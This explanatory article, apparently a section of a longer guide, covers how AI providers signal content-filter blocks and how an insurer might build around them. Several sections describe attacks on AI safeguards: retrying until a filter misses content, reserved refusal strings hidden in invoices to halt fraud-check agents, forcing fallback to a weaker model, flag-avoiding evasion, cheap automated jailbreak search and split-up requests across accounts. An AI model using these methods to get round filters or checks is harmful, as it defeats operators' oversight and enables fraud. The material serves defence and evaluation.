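Google reports a blocked reply in two ways. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked reply in the newer interface fails with an HTTP error, or with an error event if the reply is streaming. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a response with an empty content field and a reason for the stop, such as `SPII` for sensitive personal data. An alarm based on HTTP errors would miss the empty response.

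Google's error can also mislead a developer. The code `safety` covers both blocked requests and blocked replies, and the sample message is a request to modify the input. In the insurer's case, the customer's question was harmless, so rewording it might not help.

OpenAI also has codes for restricted subjects. *Cancel a response* lists the error code `bio_policy`. Another code, `cyber_policy`, can arrive mid-stream for organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain. A program that checks only the final reason for stopping would miss both.

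Azure's most dangerous case is a filter that fails without stopping the request. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes and the program gets unfiltered text with HTTP status 200, which signals success. The only sign of the failure is an error message in the `content_filter_results` field. The insurer should check that field and withhold the reply if the filter didn't run, because the text may contain the other driver's phone number.

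Bedrock gives the same stop reason whether it has masked one name or blocked the whole reply. A program will discard usable masked records if it treats every such reply as a refusal, or may try to store a refusal message as a claim if it treats them all as successes. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* recommends reading the diagnostic trace to tell the two cases apart. But the trace also contains the unmasked values, so the insurer could instead check whether the text matches its own prepared refusal message, which would mean Bedrock blocked the reply.

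Developers whose software works with several providers have to decide how many of these distinctions to keep. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has separate stop reasons for classifier refusals, filtered content and guardrail interventions. Inspect gives Anthropic's refusals the more general label `content_filter`. The insurer could translate every provider's signals into its own five outcomes: complete, masked, withheld, cut short and unfiltered. Only complete and masked records should go to the claims system, and both still have to pass the schema check.

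### Streaming and buffering

A system can't take back text it has already sent. It can delete the text from the customer's screen, but the customer may have read or copied it by then.

Microsoft and Amazon both let developers choose between waiting for the filter and sending text immediately. By default, Azure holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. For the faster mode, Microsoft promises in *Content streaming* to send a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation, and the developer's application has to remove any text it has already displayed. The other driver's phone number is only 12 characters long, so the customer could see all of it and several more sentences before the warning arrived.

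Microsoft suggests the faster mode for internal development tools and creative writing, and the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, which would include the insurer's. Amazon's faster mode has the further limitation that it can't mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

Holding text back delays it by the time taken to collect each piece and check it. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* gives the example of a gateway, a program that sits between an application and a model, collecting 50 tokens before each check. If the model writes 80 tokens a second, collecting 50 takes 50/80 = 0.625 seconds, plus the time for the check. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a smaller default for Amazon's agents of 50 characters, or about 12 tokens of English.

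The next table repeats the calculation for a 500-token reply. The last column shows the most information the stopping point can reveal, calculated with the formula from the section on hidden information.

| Tokens held back | Wait for the first text | Checks needed | Most the stopping point can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.15 seconds | 42 | 5.4 bits |
| 50 | 0.6 seconds | 10 | 3.5 bits |
| 200 | 2.5 seconds | 3 | 2 bits |
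| 500 (the whole reply) | 6.3 seconds | 1 | 1 bit |

If the system checks 50 tokens at a time and the stream stops after 150, someone probing the filter can tell only that something in tokens 151 to 200 probably triggered it, though earlier text may have contributed.

Most of the delay comes before the first chunk, because the model keeps generating text while the filter checks each chunk. With 12-token chunks, a new chunk is ready every 0.15 seconds. A check that takes 0.1 seconds can keep up, but one that takes 0.2 seconds falls further behind with every chunk.

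A phone number can also be split across two chunks, with "07700 90" at the end of one and "0417" at the start of the next. A filter that checks each chunk separately may miss it. The system should check the new chunk together with the end of the previous one, and hold back the last few characters in case they are the start of a number.

OpenAI may also delay a stream when it suspects that a user is violating its policies, so that it can run extra checks before releasing any text, according to its *Safety checks*. If the reply fails these checks, the user sees none of it. OpenAI suggests showing a loading symbol during the wait. A notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

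The insurer should wait for the whole record before passing it to the claims system. Nobody is watching the record appear, and 100 tokens take only 1.25 seconds to write. If the claims system acted on each field as it arrived, it might close a claim because of the second field before a classifier stopped the reply at the fourth. Anthropic's streams give the reason for stopping only near the end, according to its *Stop reasons and fallback*. If a second model takes over partway through, the first event still names the original model, so a log based on that event will credit the wrong one.

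### Retry loops and half-finished actions

An agent works through a task by calling a model and then a tool, often dozens of times. In Anthropic's sample code for such a loop, any response without a tool call counts as the final answer. If a developer copies this code without adding a check for refusals, the agent will treat a refusal as a finished task.

Sending a refused request back to the same model usually produces another refusal, although retrying is the standard remedy for a failed server request. If the software library, the agent and the job queue each make up to three attempts, the attempts multiply and one refused request can turn into 27. Anthropic recommends limiting retries per request, since one turn can produce several refusals if the agent has subagents (helper agents that handle parts of the task). Each subagent's calls also need their own fallback setting, because they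 don't inherit the main agent's.

Retries can weaken the filter too. Suppose a filter catches a forbidden passage 90% of the time, independently for each draft. An agent that tries ten times will get the passage through about 65% of the time, even if no one intends an attack. Real drafts of the same answer resemble one another, so the true figure may be lower. Still, an agent shouldn't retry a blocked reply unless something about the request has changed.

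A refusal can also interrupt an agent between two actions that belong together. Suppose the insurer's agent approves a repair by email, but a classifier stops it before it finishes writing the claims record. The garage then starts a repair that has no complete record in the claims system. If the agent restarts the task, it may approve the repair a second time.

The insurer can prevent this by giving each action its own number and logging the action before and after it happens. When the agent resumes, it can look up which actions it has completed. The email program should also ignore a second request with the same number. It helps to do the reversible steps first, such as writing a draft record before contacting the garage.

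Fallback can also cause an agent to repeat an action. When a second model takes over partway through a reply, it receives the first model's text but not its tool calls. If the agent ran a tool as soon as the call appeared in the stream, the second model has no record of that call and may make it again. The agent should therefore wait until the reply has finished before running any tool.

### Forcing a refusal on purpose

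Anyone who can make a filter fire can stop the work that depends on it. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and the company soon unblocked it, though several other names still stopped ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that putting the name in faint type in an image was enough to interrupt a conversation. A website owner could presumably have put the name on a page in the same way to keep ChatGPT from summarising it.

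The consequences are more serious when an agent is checking something. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* analyses reserved strings of text that make Claude models return a refusal every time. Such strings may have an innocent purpose, since Anthropic's 2025 documentation mentioned a way for developers to test how their applications handle refusals.

Olejnik considered an automated assessment that reads a design document or source code and decides which checks to run. If someone has hidden a reserved string in the document, perhaps in a footer or a pasted log, the model stops before choosing any checks, so no tool runs and the system collects no evidence. Unless the surrounding program treats the refusal as an error, the record can look like that of a completed assessment. Ordinary text on a forbidden subject might have the same effect, but Olejnik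 notes that it is less predictable because the result depends on context.

The insurer could face this if it used an agent to look for fraud. A claimant could hide such text in a repair invoice to avoid the check. If the insurer paid every claim the agent hadn't flagged, it would also pay claims whose checks had stopped early.

Olejnik mainly recommends marking a stopped assessment as incomplete and repeating it another way, such as with a filter that doesn't use a language model. The insurer would pay a claim only after the fraud check clears it, and would send any other claim to staff. Someone could then overwhelm the staff with poisoned invoices, so the insurer should also watch for a sudden rise in stopped checks and for claimants who repeatedly cause them.

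Olejnik also recommends removing reserved strings before the text reaches the model, and keeping untrusted documents separate from instructions. Removing known strings won't stop someone who uses ordinary forbidden text, so each document should have its own conversation. If the agent reads 200 invoices in one conversation, one poisoned invoice can stop the check on all of them, and it will keep causing refusals as long as it stays in the history.

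Fallback keeps the agent running, but it could give the claimant a different advantage. A poisoned invoice that triggers a switch sends the fraud check to a weaker model, and sticky routing could keep that conversation there for about an hour. If that model is worse at spotting forged receipts, a claimant could trigger the switch deliberately to improve the chances of a forgery being accepted. The insurer can reduce this risk by recording which model checked each claim and repeating any check where the model changed unexpectedly.

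## Making probing costly and testing the choice

Whichever response the insurer chooses, a prober can learn a little from it and then send another request. The insurer can make each request reveal less, and can also make sending thousands of them slow, expensive or conspicuous.

### Making refusals indistinguishable

A fixed message hides the cause of a refusal only if everything else the customer's browser receives is also the same, including the status code, any hidden fields and the model name. One request can reveal at most log₂ k bits, where k is the number of outcomes the customer can tell apart, and each visible difference increases k. Anthropic's API names a category with most refusals, so the insurer's server should log the category and send the browser only the fixed message.

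Timing is harder to hide. Anthropic explains that if the first model declines a streamed request before writing anything, the reply doesn't begin until the fallback model starts, so the wait includes the failed attempt. The delay might reveal the switch to a customer even if the insurer hid the model's name.

The usual remedy is padding, or holding every reply until a set time. Suppose ordinary replies take two to six seconds, refusals take one, and replies that the filter sends back for revision take nine. If the insurer releases everything after ten seconds, nobody can learn anything from the delay, but most customers wait four to eight seconds longer. Releasing each reply at either five or ten seconds is quicker for most people, but someone can then learn up to 1 bit from the delay.

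Adding a random delay is less effective because a prober can average it out. Suppose refusals arrive half a second sooner than answers on average, and random delays give both response times a standard deviation of two seconds. With about 250 refusals and 250 answers, a prober has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

### Limiting the number of attempts

A rate limit caps how many requests one account can send in a given time. It works well only if each request reveals little. Suppose the insurer allows 100 requests a day, and a prober wants the six-digit door code from the earlier example. If the filter reacts only to the whole code, the prober needs about 500,000 requests on average, which would take almost 14 years. If the filter reacts to each correct digit, the prober needs at most 60 and can finish in one day.

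The insurer can set a much lower limit on flagged requests. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used data from an online game, in which players try to get a password out of a model, to simulate a rule that ends the session after a set number of blocked messages. With a limit of three, their strongest set-up would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of its filters had caught individually. Those players had already had three messages blocked, so the session would have ended before their successful message.

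Such a limit can end honest users' sessions because the filter's mistakes tend to cluster. If the filter wrongly blocked 0.5% of replies at random, only about 15 in a million ten-reply sessions would contain three or more blocks. But a customer reporting that somebody else forged a receipt might trigger the filter on 20% of replies, and would then have a 32% chance of reaching three blocks within ten replies and losing the session.

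### What attacks cost when flags carry a penalty

Research on image filters shows how attackers adapt to such penalties. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied attackers who make small changes to a forbidden image until a filter accepts it. Earlier research had counted only the total number of requests. They proposed a different measure of cost:

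cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of requests, each costing c₀. Q_flagged is the number of requests the filter flags, each costing an additional c_flagged, such as the price of replacing a suspended account.

The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Testing the middle floor each time takes the fewest drops but breaks many eggs, while going up one floor at a time breaks only one. Finding the door code works the same way if the filter fires whenever the code is below a number the prober chooses. In the table, each request adds 1 to the total, and the last three columns show the average total for different penalties.

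| Search | Average requests | Flags | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the range each time | 20 | about 10 | 120 | 10,020 | 10,000,020 |
| Go up in thousands, then in ones | 1,000 | 2 | 1,020 | 3,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Go up in ones | 500,000 | 1 | 500,010 | 501,000 | 1,500,000 |

A higher penalty makes every search more expensive, but it also leads the prober to choose a search that triggers fewer flags.

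Existing attacks were not designed to avoid flags, and in tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, filters flagged 50–84% of the attacks' requests. Versions redesigned to avoid flags triggered 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer, though some needed hundreds of times more requests in total. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, the original attack triggered 172 flags in 225 requests, while the redesigned one triggered 79 in 311. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, the attacker would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the redesigned one.

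Unflagged requests can also use up an attacker's accounts. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers an attack that triggers 100 flags but makes a million unflagged requests. On a platform that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after about ten violations, the flags would use up 10 accounts and the unflagged requests about 400. The paper's attacks can be adjusted to any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged requests, and in some settings they lowered the weighted total by up to 40%. An operator therefore needs a limit on all requests as well as a stricter one on flagged requests.

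A defender can still detect an attack that raises fewer flags. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred flagged requests are enough to alert a defender, if someone is watching.

The automated jailbreak search mentioned earlier shows how cheap requests can be when there are no penalties. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports costs of about $330 for 660,000 requests against Anthropic's classifiers and about $210 for 800,000 against GPT-5's input filter. The accounts were exempt from bans, and AISI expects that an ordinary account with so many flags would probably lose access. These costs also exclude the months spent developing the method.

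### Charging for blocked requests

At one cent each, 660,000 requests would cost $6,600. This might deter a hobbyist, though not a government or a large company.

As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a request refused before the model has written anything if the classifier flagged biology, frontier model development or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. It doesn't charge if the refusal was over cybersecurity or general harms, or had no category. If a classifier stops a reply partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, whatever the category. Refused requests count towards the account's rate limit even when they are free.

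Anthropic says it aims to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the three categories because it measures few false positives in them, and it says the list may change. The charge acts as c_flagged in the formula above. A prober pays it repeatedly, but an honest user should rarely have to. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells Fable users to expect frequent switches to another model, many people doing routine work would pay the same charge.

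Refusals still burden some honest users. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards catch a large fraction of the biology requests it considers dual-use (useful for both good and harm), including drug design. If Anthropic counts these blocks as correct because the classifier is meant to catch dual-use requests, refusals that burden a legitimate drug researcher won't raise the false positive rate.

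Users can also pay for refusals triggered by text they didn't write, because the classifiers check files and search results. Suppose a poisoned invoice stops an agent with 100,000 tokens in its conversation, and the model costs $10 per million input tokens. If the refusal falls in a charged category, it costs $1, and the 27 attempts in the earlier retry example would cost $27. With fallback, the user also pays for the second model's answer, although Anthropic gives a credit for the cost of caching the conversation again.

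The charge goes to the account holder, who may not be the person probing. If one of the insurer's customers probes the assistant, Anthropic bills the insurer, so the insurer still needs its own limits for each customer.

Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. An operator that charges for refusals should also refund confirmed mistakes. Otherwise, honest users pay for the operator's errors and then spend time reporting them.

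### Detecting a prober across many accounts

Per-account limits and charges work less well against someone with thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could easily reach. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected in such campaigns by around 90–99%. This figure is for all the methods combined, so it doesn't show how much any one of them helped.

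A system can find such campaigns by comparing requests from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups each new request with similar earlier ones from all other users. A second monitor then checks whether the grouped requests together form an attack. The two monitors together caught more distributed attacks than a standard monitor and added little delay for most users, although the slowest 1% of requests took noticeably longer.

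Comparing requests is much less effective against someone who splits a forbidden task into acceptable questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that this tactic could still often get past a monitor that compared separate conversations. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. If three accounts each ask one harmless-looking question, the accounts may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. The service receives the same requests in both cases, so analysing them can't show which is true.

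Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same help. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within these limits, the best of eight realistic defences let 97.6% of attacks succeed. A ninth defence was given exact information about the help each request would provide. It could stop every attack, but only by blocking 22% of the honest requests.

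One of the eight was an adapted version of *TwinGate* (2026), an earlier system by some of the same researchers. TwinGate had substantially outperformed other defences in its original tests, but the adapted version blocked nothing within the limits in the main new test.

Visible refusals made the problem worse. In an easier version of the test, two defences held attack success to 9% and 0% when the attacker had one attempt for each piece. Allowing a second attempt raised both figures to about 99%. In another test, an attacking program that never changed its approach succeeded 47.2% of the time. One that learned only whether the service had allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time.

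These experiments used artificial tasks and traffic, so they don't show how common such attacks are. But they suggest that better analysis of requests won't be enough. Sun and colleagues recommend adding other evidence or costs, such as reliable identity checks, payment and making new accounts expensive. The insurer already has an advantage because its customers log in with a policy. A prober who wants a second identity has to buy a second policy or steal someone's login.

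### When a shared filter reveals other people's requests

A filter that compares customers' requests can also reveal them. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* tested a defence that stores a fingerprint of every uploaded image. It rejects later images that are nearly the same, because attackers often send many slight variations of one picture. But anyone can then upload an image and learn from a rejection that somebody has probably sent it before.

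The researchers submitted 1,000 images as ordinary users, then tried to tell them apart from 1,000 others by uploading all 2,000. They classified every image correctly. Detectors that look for attempts to copy a model would have the same weakness if they compared requests from all users.

Suppose the insurer's assistant accepts photographs and uses such a filter. The customer suspects that Marta Silva was the other driver, so they upload a picture of her dented car from her social media page. If the assistant rejects it as a near-copy, Silva has probably sent that picture to the insurer, which suggests that she is a customer too.

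Comparing requests only within each account would prevent this leak, but it would miss a prober who uses several accounts. The insurer could instead compare requests across accounts without letting a match change the reply. A match would alert staff, who could investigate accounts with many matches and act later. A suspension might still reveal something, but the prober would struggle to tell which request had caused it. The insurer should also delete old fingerprints so that the filter can't reveal the requests they came from.

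### A test plan

The insurer should run the same tests on each response it is considering, using invented customers and claim files.

| Measure | How to measure it | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Protected values recovered per 1,000 probes | Plant invented secrets and ask testers to state them | 0, or no better than guessing |
| An observer's accuracy | Ask someone to say whether the filter fired, with equal numbers of each case | 50% |
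| False positives | Count the acceptable outputs that the filter flags | 0% |
| Valid-format rate | Check records against the schema after the filter has fired | 100% |
| Task completion | Give honest testers real tasks, with and without the filter | No difference |

For the first measure, testers should adapt their requests to earlier replies, and a value should count as recovered even if they inferred it from refusals. A program that only searches the replies for secrets would miss values inferred this way, as it would have in the study by Deep and colleagues. If 1,000 independent probes recover nothing, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, at 95% confidence. The insurer should also record how many flags each tester triggers before succeeding, which Debenedetti and colleagues suggest as a measure of a defence's strength.

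The observer should first see only the text, and then also the length and timing of each reply. An observer who is guessing will usually score between 45% and 55% over 400 trials, so a score of 60% indicates a leak. If the secret is whether a person exists, the insurer can prepare pairs of claim files that differ only in that fact and ask the observer which file the assistant was using.

False positives are rare, so measuring them takes a large sample. The insurer needs roughly 19,000 acceptable outputs to estimate a rate of about 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points. The sample should include difficult cases, such as replies to customers reporting forged receipts.

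The valid-format rate has to cover only the records where the filter fired. If the filter fires on 0.6% of records and breaks the format of each one, 99.4% of all records will still be valid.

Measuring task completion reveals damage that the other measures miss. Pfister and colleagues found that telling a model to protect a password made its answers to ordinary questions shorter and changed their content, even when it didn't refuse, so an insurer that counted only refusals would have missed the damage.

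### Weighing security against usefulness

*Gandalf the Red* offers a way to combine such results into one score. Pfister and colleagues at the security company Lakera measure security as the share of attackers who never succeed, and usefulness as the share of honest sessions in which the system blocks nothing. The second measure is strict, since a filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of replies at random interrupts about 5% of ten-reply sessions.

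The score is a weighted average of security (Q) and usefulness (R), with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Suppose a strict filter stops 95% of attackers and leaves 80% of honest sessions uninterrupted, while a lenient one stops 80% of attackers and leaves 98% uninterrupted. With λ, the weight on uninterrupted honest sessions, at 0.2, the strict filter scores 0.92 and the lenient one 0.84. With λ at 0.5, the lenient filter scores higher, 0.89 to 0.875. The two are equal when λ is about 0.45. The operator has to choose λ, and so has to state how much an interrupted customer matters.

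To study attackers, Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players across 36,286 sessions in October and early November 2024. The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application, and varied the order of the main defences. Players had to type the password into a separate box, so the results count passwords players worked out as well as those the model printed.

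Honest users were harder to represent than attackers. To stand in for honest users' prompts, Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 that they had written to resemble attacks. Most defences scored much better on one set than on the other, so a usefulness score means little unless the test prompts resemble those the operator's own users send.

Pfister and colleagues also sent the same attacks to three defences: a text search, a second model acting as a checker, and a long set of security instructions. Only 14.5% of the attacks failed against all three. The defences therefore caught different attacks, and combining them improved security, but their false positives also add up if any one of them can block a reply. Pfister and colleagues recommend trying every combination of the defences and keeping the one with the highest score.

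Assistants limited to particular topics were harder to attack. With GPT-4o mini, players beat an average of 1.12 levels against such an assistant, compared with 1.50 against a general chatbot. This is encouraging for an insurer whose assistant only discusses claims, although the models are now old and the game tested only one kind of secret.

### Base rates and the cost of false alarms

As with the decoys in the earlier example, most of a filter's interventions affect honest users if violations are rare. Suppose the insurer's assistant writes a million outputs. At the same rates as in that example, 1,000 of them (0.1%) violate its policy, and the filter catches 950 of those (95%) and wrongly flags 4,995 of the rest (0.5%). About 84% of its interventions are therefore on acceptable outputs.

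The same arithmetic applies to charges for blocked requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for this purpose have a false positive rate below 0.1%. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and violations were as rare as in the insurer's example, a filter that caught 950 violations would also flag 999 acceptable requests, so slightly more than half of the charges would fall on honest users.

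To compare responses, the insurer has to put a cost on each kind of mistake. Suppose a false refusal costs £10, because the customer calls the claims team. A false redaction costs £1, because the reply is usually still useful. A false fallback costs £3, because the second model hasn't seen the claim file and gives a more general answer.

Now suppose the filter is right, and a violation that gets through costs £200. Refusal always prevents it. Redaction fails 10% of the time because some clue remains, so it costs £20 on average. Fallback fails 3% of the time, so it costs £6 on average. The 50 violations the filter misses cost the same under every response, so the table omits them. Costs are rounded to the nearest £100.

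| Violation rate | Correct interventions | False interventions | Refusal | Redaction | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 5,000 | £50,000 | £6,900 | £15,600 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 4,995 | £50,000 | £24,000 | £20,700 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 4,950 | £49,500 | £195,000 | £71,900 |
| 10% | 95,000 | 4,500 | £45,000 | £1,904,500 | £583,500 |

Redaction does the least harm overall when violations are very rare, because almost every intervention is then a mistake and redaction damages an acceptable reply the least. Fallback becomes less harmful at a violation rate of about 0.08%, and refusal at about 0.6%.

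The ranking depends on the assumed costs. The table leaves out the inconvenience to the customer when the filter is right, which is reasonable if most violations come from probers. But honest customers can cause violations too, like the customer whose draft contained the other driver's phone number. If every correct intervention inconvenienced a customer as much as a false one, fallback would rank above refusal at every violation rate.

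The insurer should therefore make this calculation separately for each filter and leave out responses that can't work, such as masking a few words in forgery instructions. It can also vary its response by conversation. If one reply in ten violates the policy in conversations with two earlier flags, the last row applies to those conversations, and the insurer could start refusing there while still masking elsewhere. The change reveals little if it depends only on flags the customer has already seen.
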